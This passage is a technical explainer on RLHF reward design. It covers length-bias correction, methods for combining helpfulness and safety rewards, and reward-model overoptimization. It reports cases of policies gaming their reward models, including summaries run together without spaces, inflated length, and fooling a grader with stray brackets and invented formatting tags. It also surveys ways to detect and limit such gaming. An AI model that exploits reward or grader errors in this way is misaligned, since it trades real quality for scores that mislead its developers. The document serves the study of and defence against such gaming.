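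But a correlation near zero doesn't mean that the length bias has gone. The researchers also measured accuracy separately for test pairs in which people preferred the longer response and pairs in which they preferred the shorter one:

| Reward model | Accuracy when the longer response is better | Accuracy when the shorter response is better |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| *ODIN* | 82.4% | 45.4% |

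People preferred the longer response in 66% of the pairs. From these figures, the ordinary reward model chose the longer response about 78% of the time and *ODIN* about 73%, so most of the excess over the human rate remained. This is probably because the loss measures correlation across a batch of different prompts, so a preference for longer answers to the same prompt can survive if differences between prompts cancel it out. PPO compares responses to the same prompt, so it can still exploit that preference. This may be why *ODIN* failed in Fu and colleagues' comparison, where the policy's responses grew to four times their original length.

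### Correcting the score after training

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* needs no retraining. It assumes that the score is the true reward plus a bias that depends only on length, estimates the bias from a set of scored responses, and subtracts it:

$$r_{\text{cal}}(x,y)=r(x,y)-\hat b(|y|)$$

The estimate $\hat b$ comes from a locally weighted regression. To find the typical score at 800 characters, for example, the program fits a line to responses of about that length, giving the most weight to those closest to 800. Unlike a fixed length penalty, the resulting curve can rise steeply for short responses and flatten out for long ones. Fitting 300,000 responses takes about 30 seconds on one processor.

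Across 33 reward models, calibration reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.29 to 0.02, while the fixed penalty for length reduced it only to 0.21. The best version combined both methods and raised accuracy on the RewardBench test set by an average of 3.1 points.

The training experiments used DPO, with the reward models choosing the better and worse response to each prompt. In one pair of runs on Llama-3-8B, the length-controlled win rate was 41.0% with the original scores and 50.5% with the calibrated ones. A fixed length penalty reached 48.4%, so most of the gain doesn't require the regression.

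Calibration assumes that true quality is unrelated to length on average. If longer answers really are better on some prompts, the method removes that difference along with the bias. PPO raises two further problems that the DPO test couldn't reveal. The curve is fitted to the lengths in the sample, so it soon becomes unreliable if the policy starts writing longer responses. The regression also pools scores from all prompts, even though each prompt's scores have an arbitrary zero point. Subtracting each prompt's average score first would probably give a cleaner estimate.

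### Adding scores with different spreads

Most projects with several goals use a weighted sum of scores. Equal weights rarely give the scores equal influence, because each reward model has its own scale. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.5 for a helpfulness score and 5 for a safety score. The table shows how far two responses are from the average on each score.

| | Helpfulness | Safety | Plain sum | Sum after dividing by standard deviations |
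|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | +1.0 | −1.0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Response B | −1.0 | +2.0 | 1.0 | −1.6 |

Response A is far more helpful than average and almost as safe, while response B is very unhelpful and slightly safer. Adding the raw helpfulness and safety scores puts B ahead by 1 point, which is decisive at β = 0.05. Dividing each score by its standard deviation before adding them puts A ahead instead.

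If the two scores are independent and normally distributed, safety accounts for 99% of the variance of the plain sum. The sum ranks two random responses in the same order as the safety score 97% of the time, and in the same order as the helpfulness score 53% of the time, when chance would give 50%.

As with a single score, the standard deviations should come from the starting model's responses to the same prompt and stay fixed. If they were updated during training, then once nearly all responses were safe, the program would magnify the small remaining differences in the safety score until they counted as much as real differences in helpfulness.

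Summing rewards can cause problems that rescaling doesn't solve. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) notes that several slightly positive scores can hide one that is dangerously low. A sum also gives as much credit for improving an excellent quality as for improving a poor one by the same amount.

### Rules that protect the lowest score

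Meta's Llama 2 chat models, released in 2023, were trained with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, each of which used a sigmoid to score responses between 0 and 1. The reward was the safety score if Meta had marked the prompt as likely to draw an unsafe answer or if the safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise, it was the helpfulness score. Meta then inverted the sigmoid, whitened the result, and subtracted the KL penalty.

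Under this rule, helpfulness cannot make up for a response that looks unsafe. On ordinary prompts, extra safety above the threshold does not raise the reward. The reward ignores helpfulness on the marked prompts, so it gives the policy no incentive to do more than refuse politely. The switch between scores can also lower the reward when a response becomes safer. A response with a safety output of 0.14 gets a reward of −1.8 after inverting the sigmoid. If a small edit raises its safety output to 0.16 and its helpfulness output is 0.05, the reward drops to −2.9.

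A stricter rule takes the lowest of several scores. The *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) applies this rule to pass-or-fail checks of format, length and diversity when training with GRPO. A response earns 1 if it passes all three checks and 0 otherwise.

Wang and colleagues get a smoother version from the log-sigmoid. If the judgements of a given response on each quality are independent, the probability that it is good on every count is the product of the separate probabilities. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the reward is

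$$u(x,y)=\sum_k\log\sigma\big(r_k(x,y)-r_{k,\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

One response might have a 90% chance of beating the reference answer on helpfulness and the same chance on harmlessness, while another has chances of 45% and 99%. Their raw scores add up to the same total, so a plain sum doesn't separate them. Their chances of beating the reference on both criteria are 81% and 45%, and at β = 1 the new reward favours the first response by 1.8 to 1.

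Without explicit weights, the reference answers determine how much each quality counts. If the reference for one quality is low, the policy soon reaches the flat part of that quality's reward curve and then gains more by improving the others. The method also assumes that the qualities are independent. If two reward models measure almost the same thing, the sum counts it twice.

In their PPO experiments, Wang and colleagues compared this log-sigmoid reward with a weighted sum of raw scores, using the best of nine weights they tried, 0.6 for helpfulness. They counted a response as a success if a larger reward model scored it above the supervised model's median on both qualities. The log-sigmoid reward succeeded more often at every KL divergence. Close to the starting model, where the policy exploits the reward little, the advantage seems to come from combining the scores better. Further away,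 flattening high scores also seems to help. However, the measure of success matches what the log-sigmoid reward maximizes, and the raw scores had no upper limit. A weighted sum of bounded scores would have been a harder baseline.

### Constraints with learned weights

Another approach treats safety as a requirement to meet, which removes the need to decide how much helpfulness a unit of safety is worth. Dai and colleagues train a reward model $r$ for helpfulness and a *cost model* $C$ for harm, then look for the policy that satisfies

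$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)]+d\le 0$$

where $d$ sets how strict the requirement is. The limit only makes sense if the cost has a meaningful zero, which comparisons alone can't provide. Labellers therefore also marked each response as safe or harmful, checking 14 categories of harm, and the cost model's loss pushes harmful responses above zero and safe ones below it.

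To solve the problem, the program maximizes $r-\mu C$ and adjusts the multiplier μ as it trains. μ rises while the average cost is above the limit, which gives safety more weight, and falls once the policy meets the limit. The controller that steers β towards a target KL divergence works on the same principle.

Over three rounds of data collection and training, the share of responses from a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model that human evaluators judged harmful fell from 53% to 2.5%. The evaluators also rated the final model much more helpful. These gains can't all be attributed to the constraint, because from the second round the researchers also added new prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, which would probably have helped any method.

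A more direct test compared the learned multiplier with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 0.5 or less, or 5 or more, improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 were more balanced, but GPT-4 still judged their results worse than those of the learned multiplier. In theory some fixed weight should do as well, because with a KL penalty and a flexible enough policy, the best policy under the constraint is also the best policy for one particular μ. With the learned multiplier, developers don't have to search for that weight. The multiplier can also change the balance during training, but if μ becomes large, the KL penalty becomes weak relative to the rest of the reward.

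The constraint applies to the average cost. If 90% of responses have a cost of −1 and 10% have a cost of 5, the average is −0.4, so the policy satisfies the constraint at $d = 0$ even though 10% of its responses are clearly harmful. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds that the method gives no formal guarantee that the trained model will satisfy even the average constraint, and proposes a constraint that must hold with high probability. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), a later method constrains the whole distribution of costs.

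In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) constrain the useful scores themselves. Their policy stays as close as possible to the starting model while bringing each score to a chosen target. If a score overshoots, its multiplier can turn negative to bring it back down. Each reward has its own advantage, and the multipliers determine how PPO combines these advantages. Early in training, the critic's predictions are too inaccurate to show whether the policy meets its targets, so the program uses the rewards actually received.

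The test was small. GPT-2 continued everyday conversations, with one reward for resembling the original reply and another for matching its intent, and other automatic measures stood in for human judgement. The constrained method beat PPO with fixed weights, although both had ten preliminary runs for tuning. It also held up better when training ran three times as long, because the best fixed weights depend on when training stops. Targets 10% too high or too low gave worse results. The right targets also differed when the researchers considered both rewards together, so developers can't find each target separately.

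### A fixed penalty for breaking the limit

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, drop the learned multiplier. With $J_R$ as the average reward and $J_C$ as the average cost minus its limit, they maximize

$$J_R-\mu\max(J_C,\,0)$$

with μ fixed. Safety has no effect on the update while the policy is within the limit, and counts at full strength as soon as it isn't.

If scores lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, breaking the limit can raise the policy's score by at most $R_{\max}$, so the best policy never exceeds the limit by more than $R_{\max}/\mu$. (The paper states this bound for scores between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, which doubles the possible gain and therefore the bound.) But an ordinary reward model's score has no fixed maximum, and the researchers chose a moderate μ without using $R_{\max}$. This guarantee also applies only to the average cost measured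 by the cost model, and only for a policy trained to its optimum.

The cost model may therefore matter more than the form of the penalty. Pandit and colleagues found that the cost model from *Safe RLHF* reacted to keywords. For example, when a reply to a question about a novel said to call a locksmith or wait, the model marked it as unsafe. They blame the comparisons, which force one of two harmless responses to have the higher cost. They also argue that $k$ responses give $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons but only $k$ safety labels. This overstates the imbalance, because the loss in *Safe RLHF* includes both responses' labels in every comparison. Still, the *Safe RLHF* cost model classified only about 85% of responses correctly in the later rounds. The replacement learns from safe-or-unsafe labels alone, and its classifications match people's judgments about 92% of the time. Human evaluators preferred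 the resulting policy in about 60% of comparisons, but this result combines the effects of the new cost model and the new penalty.

### Giving each reward to its own tokens

When training uses groups of responses, the order of adding and normalizing also matters. Suppose four responses to a prompt have these pass-or-fail rewards:

| Response | Format | Correctness | Advantage, adding first | Advantage, normalizing first |
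|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.37 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.37 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.37 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.63 |

GRPO adds the rewards before normalizing them, so it can't distinguish a well-formatted wrong answer from a badly formatted right one. GDPO, a 2026 variant, separates the two cases by normalizing each reward within the group before adding them, but this also gives more weight to whichever failure is rarer. A correct answer can therefore get the lowest advantage in its group if it is the only one with bad formatting, which a developer may not want.

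Both methods still give every token in a response the same advantage. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) directs each reward to the tokens it concerns. The program runs the model over its finished response twice, once with the information that every checker uses and once without the information for one reward, such as the required format or the error message from a failed database query. If leaving this information out changes the model's prediction at a token, that token is relevant to the reward and gets a larger share of that reward's advantage. The average advantage across the response stays the same.

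The tests covered writing database queries, following instructions with several checkable constraints, and calling software tools. All three used rewards that a program can verify and GRPO-style training. On database queries, a 7-billion-parameter model had an average accuracy of 70.9% with GRPO, 71.6% with GDPO and 73.2% with token assignment. On instruction following, another model of that size scored 56.5%, 56.7% and 57.4% with the same three methods.

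It is unclear how much of this would carry over to human preferences. A learned safety score has no accompanying error message or reference answer to show the model, although the instructions given to labellers might serve. The token weights also depend on the finished response, so the update no longer follows the exact gradient of the objective, as with the sentence-based method in the previous section. PPO with a critic has no groups to normalize within, but it can compute a separate advantage for each reward, as Moskovitz and colleagues did.

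### The pretraining term

The pretraining bonus that Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT adds the log-probability of ordinary text $z$, drawn from GPT-3's pretraining data, directly to the objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\!\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\kappa\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\pi(z)\big]$$

The coefficient κ was 27.8. For each minibatch, the program computed the PPO and pretraining gradients one after the other and added them.

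Putting this term in the reward would achieve nothing, because the policy didn't generate the pretraining text. Every response in the batch would get the same bonus, which wouldn't help the policy learn which responses to prefer. In the loss, the term acts directly on the model's parameters, without going through the critic, the advantages or PPO's clipping.

The weight on the pretraining term, κ, doesn't scale with the other settings. If a developer doubles the scores and β, the optimal policy for the reward alone stays the same, but the pretraining term counts for half as much in the objective. Advantage normalization hides this in practice by keeping the size of the PPO gradient steady. A κ tuned with normalization on may be far too strong or too weak with it off.

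The term also requires suitable text. Dai and colleagues had no access to their base model's pretraining data, so they used Alpaca's 52,000 instructions and answers. Such text can help preserve the model's ability to follow instructions, but it covers much less of what the model learned in pretraining.

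## How far the score can be pursued

Most of the reward usually comes from a learned score, and PPO eventually finds responses that the reward model rates more highly than people do. From then on, the score keeps rising while quality falls, which is called overoptimization. The reward alone can't be used to detect this, and having people rate every checkpoint is expensive.

### Two runs that failed while their reward rose

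Two of the 1-billion-parameter summarization policies trained by Huang and colleagues drifted to KL divergences of about 50 and 85 nats. Both earned a higher total reward, which is what PPO optimizes, even though the KL penalty, with β at 0.05, subtracted roughly 2.5 and 4.25 points. Yet GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. One summary began "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia" and continued without spaces.

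Even before PPO started, Huang and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter reward models already agreed with GPT-3.5's choices only about 40% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. The 2.8-billion-parameter models agreed 73% of the time and the 6.9-billion-parameter models 77%. GPT-3.5 also judged the final summaries, so part of the low win rate may reflect this disagreement, but few human readers would want summaries without spaces between words either.

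### Measuring quality with a gold model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model in place of human raters to avoid the cost of collecting many human ratings. This *gold* model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, and its score was treated as the true quality of a response. In each of 100,000 pairs of responses, the one with the higher gold score was labelled as preferred. The researchers kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained smaller *proxy* models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then used PPO to train a policy, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, to maximize a proxy's score, and scored the same responses with the gold model. Only one set of PPO experiments used a KL penalty.

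The gold score rose, peaked and fell, and one formula fitted all the PPO runs well:

$$R(d)=d\,\big(\alpha_{\text{RL}}-\beta_{\text{RL}}\log d\big),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

$R$ is the gain in gold score over the starting policy. The researchers estimated the constants $\alpha_{\text{RL}}$ and $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ from the runs, and $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ is unrelated to the penalty coefficient β.

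The gain peaks where its derivative is zero, at $\log d=\alpha_{\text{RL}}/\beta_{\text{RL}}-1$. If $x$ is the distance $d$ divided by its value at the peak, the gain as a fraction of its maximum is $x(1-\log x)$, whatever the constants are.

| KL divergence, relative to the peak | Share of the best gain |
|---|---|
| One quarter | 85% |
| One half | 95% |
| Equal | 100% |
| Double | 92% |
| Four times | 61% |
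| 7.4 times | 0% |

The curve is flat around the peak, so a developer doesn't have to stop at exactly the right moment. But stopping much too late is worse than stopping much too early. The formula can't hold very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta_{\text{RL}}$, while $\alpha_{\text{RL}}$ hardly changed. The peak depends exponentially on the ratio $\alpha_{\text{RL}}/\beta_{\text{RL}}$, so a small decrease in $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ can shift it considerably. For example, if $\alpha_{\text{RL}}$ is 0.6 and $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ is 0.2, the gold score peaks at 55 nats with a gain of 1.5. Lowering $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ to 0.18 moves the peak to 106 nats and raises the gain to 1.9.

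More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, while training on the same comparisons four times didn't change it.

Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score and gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

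Gao and colleagues distinguish two causes of the shortfall in gold score. If the proxy's score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, part of any gain in the score is only noise. When the noise variance is one third that of quality, three quarters of the gain is real. This noise makes quality rise more slowly than the score, but never makes quality fall. They attribute the fall mainly to text unlike the reward model's training data. For instance, longer answers may always have been better in that data, so the reward model keeps rewarding length after it stops helping.

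Overoptimization against real human judgements could be worse than in these experiments. The gold model's labels had no noise. The gold and proxy models also both came from the GPT-3 family, so they may share errors. The experiments also left out cases where labellers prefer an answer that only looks right.

### What later work confirmed and revised

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reproduced the rise and fall with open models. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and their gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences. They also tested a more realistic version in which 25% of the labels were wrong.

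The same hump appears without PPO. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained summarization models with DPO and two related methods, and used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of a gold score. The formula from Gao and colleagues fitted well, but a quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the hump's exact shape is less certain than its existence. When the KL constraint was weak, most runs did best after a quarter of the first pass through the data. The 1-billion-parameter model began to overoptimize almost at once, while larger ones were less prone to this. In DPO the policy also serves as the reward model, which may be why its size mattered more here than in the PPO experiments.

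Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, revise the theory. Earlier work had described the best achievable gain in score as roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence. The exact relation follows from the optimal policy $\pi^*$, whose log-ratio is $r/\beta-\log Z$. Averaging this over the optimal policy's responses gives the reverse KL, and averaging it over the reference model's responses gives minus the forward KL. Subtracting the second average from the first leaves

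$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]=\beta\,\Big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi^*)\Big]$$

If scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the two divergences are equal and the gain is $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, so the square-root rule is exact.

A second identity gives the change in true quality $q$ when the policy maximizes the learned score $r$:

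$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[q]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[q]=\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left(q,\ \frac{e^{r/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{r/\beta}]}\right)$$

Everything on the right concerns the starting model's responses, so a developer can estimate it before training. The method is to score a sample with both the reward model and a trusted judge, weight each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, and see whether the weighted average quality is above the plain average. (The estimator printed in the paper swaps the two rewards in one term; this version follows the theorem.)

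Overoptimization can occur with only four equally likely responses. Suppose the reward model scores them 0, 1, 2 and 3, while their true qualities are 0, 1, 2 and 0.5, so only the last score is wrong.

| β | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.50 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 2.08 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 2.49 | 0.88 |
| 0.3 | 2.96 | 0.55 |

At small β the highest-scoring response dominates the estimate, so it takes a very large sample to get a reliable figure.

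Monteiro Paes and colleagues also prove that the gap between training on the true reward and training on the learned one grows exponentially with the reward model's error and with 1/β. This is because the optimal policy weights each response by exp(reward/β). If the reward model overrates a response by half a point, the policy overweights it by a factor of about 150 at β = 0.1 and 22,000 at β = 0.05.

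In their safety and summarization experiments, PPO, GRPO and DPO all fell well short of the best score possible at a given KL divergence. Best-of-*n* sampling, which draws *n* responses and keeps the one with the highest score, came close to it. Gao and colleagues found that PPO needs far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* for the same gain. Picking the best of 1,000 responses gives a KL divergence of only about 6 nats. Part of PPO's divergence therefore does not raise the score, and a safe KL divergence for one method may be far too high or too low for another.

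### Does the KL penalty do more than stop training early?

Gao and colleagues also ran PPO with several strengths of KL penalty. At a given KL divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. A stronger penalty only made the policy settle at an earlier point on the same curve, much as stopping the run early would. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. The researchers warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to PPO's settings.

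Results from two other projects seem to contradict this, but neither project compared policies at equal divergence. Labellers gave poor ratings to InstructGPT models trained without a penalty, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained mostly on Chinese prompts needed one to stay stable in long runs. In either project, an unpenalized run might have done as well if it had stopped sooner.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* comes closer to a direct test, although it used a variant of GRPO instead of PPO. The researchers chose a stopping point for every run from its win rate during training, so a penalty that acted only as early stopping should have added little. The penalty raised the win rate of a 3-billion-parameter model from 44.2% to 52.8%, and it also helped two smaller models. The researchers tuned the penalty's strength, which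 gave the penalized runs more chances to do well, but 8.6 points is a large gain to come from tuning alone.

The two findings may concern different things. Gao and colleagues took their curves from checkpoints along each run. Eisenstein and colleagues object that a policy passing through 10 nats during training may not be the best policy at 10 nats. Longer training under a penalty could find a better one. They therefore trained a separate policy for each β, roughly to convergence, and found that the penalty and more robust reward models complemented each other.

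A penalty strong enough to prevent overoptimization by itself can also reduce the model's final quality. In Coste and colleagues' experiments with noisy labels and a single 44-million-parameter reward model, preventing overoptimization this way took a β of 0.2, which lowered the final gold score considerably. The penalty is most useful to developers who can't measure quality often enough to stop training at the right time, and they will usually want a weaker one combined with other safeguards.

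### When the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed

*Catastrophic Goodhart* argues that a KL penalty can fail however strong it is. The argument treats the score as true quality plus an error, and calls the error heavy-tailed if very large values are more common than under any exponential distribution. Formally, for every $t>0$,

$$\lim_{x\to\infty}e^{tx}\,P(\text{error}>x)=\infty$$

Suppose errors above $x$ points occur with probability $1/x^3$ under the starting model. Errors above 1,000 points then occur once in a billion responses. A policy that produces them once in 100 responses raises its average score by at least 10 points, but its KL divergence from the starting model is only 0.15 nats because the other 99 responses are ordinary. If the policy produces errors above 100,000 points once in 10,000 responses, the average gain is still at least 10 points and the divergence is 0.0024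 nats. If scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a gain of 10 points would require at least 50 nats.

At β = 0.05, the first of these policies receives 10 points of reward and a penalty of less than 0.01 points, but its average quality is about the same as before training. A controller that holds the KL divergence at a target would not prevent this either.

The theorem proves that such policies exist, but PPO may not find them. PPO can reinforce a one-in-a-billion response only after sampling it, which is unlikely unless reinforcing less extreme responses gradually makes it more probable. Bounding the reward removes the problem, because no response can then score 1,000 points.

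The errors of actual reward models may not be heavy-tailed. The researchers scored 30,000 random token sequences with two reward models, based on networks of 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They also used the larger model to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, except that the larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. A search for adversarial text found a sequence that scored about 1.9 points above average, but it was so improbable that using it in 1% of responses would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by 0.02 points. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible text, so more extreme errors could exist.

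Errors without heavy tails can also be a reason not to rely on the penalty alone if they depend on quality, as the researchers suspect they do in practice. In their counterexample, quality is normally distributed and scores are noisy only for responses within one standard deviation of average quality. The errors average zero at every level of quality, yet the very highest scores almost all go to middling responses, so selecting for ever higher scores can't raise average quality without limit. (The paper puts the eventual average at 0, but it should be 1, since the better responses within the noisy range still have an advantage.)

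### Using several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, a response that one overrates may get a lower score from the others. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores in three ways: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The table applies these rules to two responses, using 0.5 as the multiple.

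| | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 1.0, 1.2, 1.1, 0.9, 4.8 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.67 |
| Response B | 1.5 from each model | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The mean still prefers response A, which fooled one model badly. The other rules prefer response B.

In PPO without a KL penalty, the lowest score and the variance rule reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty with β = 0.01, a twentieth of what a single reward model needed, prevented overoptimization without a noticeable loss of performance. Four or five reward models were enough. The improvement also held for 1.3-billion-parameter reward models, which were almost as large as the policy. Coste and colleagues estimated KL divergence with k2, which becomes inaccurate as the policy drifts, so their KL values aren't comparable with those of Gao and colleagues.

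Eisenstein and colleagues are more cautious about pursuing the score. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, and made five reward models from each. The 25 reward models of a given size were about equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. But two reward models from different pretraining runs ranked different responses first out of 16 more than half the time. During PPO, the reward models' rankings of the policy's responses diverged further, especially when β was small.

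Ensembles of five models from different pretraining runs worked better than ensembles of models from the same run, and both worked better than a single reward model. The policies still exploited errors that all five models shared. Summaries became too short when the reward measured factual consistency and too wordy when it measured general quality, and the assistant overused formulaic answers. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also show theoretically that enlarging an ensemble averages out independent, zero-mean errors but does not remove a shared bias.

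Running several reward models is also slow. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gives one shared network several output layers and uses the lowest of their scores. This saves computation, but the outputs share all their pretraining, and Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest this limits how much their errors differ. Eisenstein and colleagues, by contrast, found that using the lowest score worked worse than using the mean or median.

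Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, build the variety of an ensemble into a single reward model. They copy parts of a network into eight "experts", one of which is always active, train them on preferences, and average their weights into one ordinary network. In PPO with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the gold score still fell after its peak, but it ended well above the score reached with an ordinary reward model. The policy trained with the best version won 36% of comparisons against the policy trained with an ordinary reward model and lost 21%. Against a policy trained on the mean score of a four-model ensemble, it won 22% and lost 18%. Scoring took no longer than with one ordinary model, while the ensemble took four times as long.

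However, these reward models were weak. The ordinary one picked the preferred answer 45% of the time on a public helpfulness test, and the merged one 58%. The gold model was also trained on the same preference data, so it may have missed errors that came from the data.

### Resetting the reference model and flattening the reward

A policy may also exploit the reward model less if it avoids sharp peaks in the score, where a small change to the policy would lose much of the reward. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, from February 2026, argues that such peaks are often errors, since true quality rarely changes so abruptly. It tests two ways of avoiding them, both using GRPO, a PPO variant that has no critic.

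The first method periodically replaces the reference model with the current policy. If each stage reaches its optimum, the policy after $i$ stages is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\,i\,r/\beta}$, as if β were $i$ times smaller. In practice, no constant β did as well as the resets. After each reset, the gradient grew, then shrank once the reward had levelled off. As the gradient shrank, the reward model became more accurate on the policy's responses, so it is important not to reset as soon as the reward stops rising.

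The table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter gold model preferred each policy's Reddit summaries to the reference summaries.

| Policy | Fixed reference model | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

The second method penalizes the size of the gradient directly. With $J(\theta)$ as the policy's average score and $c$ as the strength of the penalty, it maximizes

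$$J(\theta)-c\,\|\nabla J(\theta)\|^2$$

To estimate the gradient of the extra term, the program computes the ordinary gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it and computes the gradient again. It uses the difference between the two to make the gradient smaller. In one mathematics experiment, the extra computation lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which added little to the total time because generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

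The researchers compared both methods on general instructions, using early stopping in every run. The table shows win rates against reference answers.

| Method | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regularization | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
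| Gradient regularization, no KL penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Gradient regularization helped most when the reward model was inaccurate. GPT-4.1 nano supplied both the preference labels and the final judgements, so the test can't detect errors in that model's judgements. The theory assumes continuous actions, whereas a language model picks discrete tokens. The method also doesn't protect against a broad region in which the reward model is wrong.

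Neither method has comparable evidence for use with PPO and a critic. Resets are also risky because they let the policy drift any distance from the original model. OpenAI's researchers, in their project on summarizing novels, avoided using a PPO policy as the next reference model because that would have preserved the policy's bad behavior.

### Collecting fresh comparisons

New human comparisons can correct the reward model's mistakes, which the other methods only work around. If people compare the current policy's responses and the developer retrains the reward model on their choices, the training data will include the kinds of responses the policy now produces.

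Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their formula. Suppose the policy covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. The total gain is

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha_{\text{RL}}-\beta_{\text{RL}}\log\frac{d}{k}\Big)=R(d)+\beta_{\text{RL}}\,d\,\log k$$

At the distance where a single round would peak, two rounds would give 69% more gain and four rounds 139% more. These figures are optimistic because they assume that every new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add up. They also can't hold for very short rounds, where the original formula breaks down. Fresh comparisons reduce the errors from unfamiliar text, but not the loss from ordinary noise. If a new reward model learns only from the latest round, very small rounds may achieve nothing, given the threshold of about 2,000 comparisons.

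### What to watch and when to stop

Several measurements can give early warning, and each can miss a failure that another would catch.

| Measurement | Warning sign | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | Much higher than in other runs with the same settings | Whether the drift is good or bad |
| Response length | Steady growth | Longer answers may be better |
| Perplexity of the policy's responses under the policy itself | Steady fall, as responses become more predictable | Some fall is normal |
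| Distribution of raw scores | A growing tail of very high scores | A gradual rise in all scores |
| Disagreement between reward models | Growing variance | Errors that all the models share |
| Size of the gradient | A rise after it had settled | Broad regions of wrong scores |
| Independent judge | A flat or falling win rate while the score rises | The judge's own biases |

In the two failed 1-billion-parameter runs, KL divergence was the clearest numerical sign of failure during training, though reading a few summaries would have been enough to reveal it. A divergence of 85 nats over at most 53 tokens means that the policy typically gave each token at least five times the probability that the reference model did.

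Disagreement between reward models is informative even if PPO uses only their mean. In Coste and colleagues' runs with noisy labels, the variance between reward models grew about 2.5-fold when PPO maximized the mean, but by only 20% when it also penalized the variance. The evidence for watching the gradient comes from mathematics problems graded by a language model, where the gradient grew as the policy began to fool the grader with stray brackets and invented formatting tags. In the worst of these unregularized runs, true accuracy fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9% at the end.

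The independent judge matters most, and it should share as little as possible with the reward model. Some researchers train two reward models on separate halves of the comparisons and use one only for measurement. Eisenstein and colleagues caution that this method understates overoptimization if both models come from the same pretrained model. A better judge would be a language model trained on neither the preference data nor the reward model's pretraining data, with people checking a sample of its decisions. If the judge agrees with the reward model less than half the time on the starting policy's responses, the developer should fix the reward model before running PPO.

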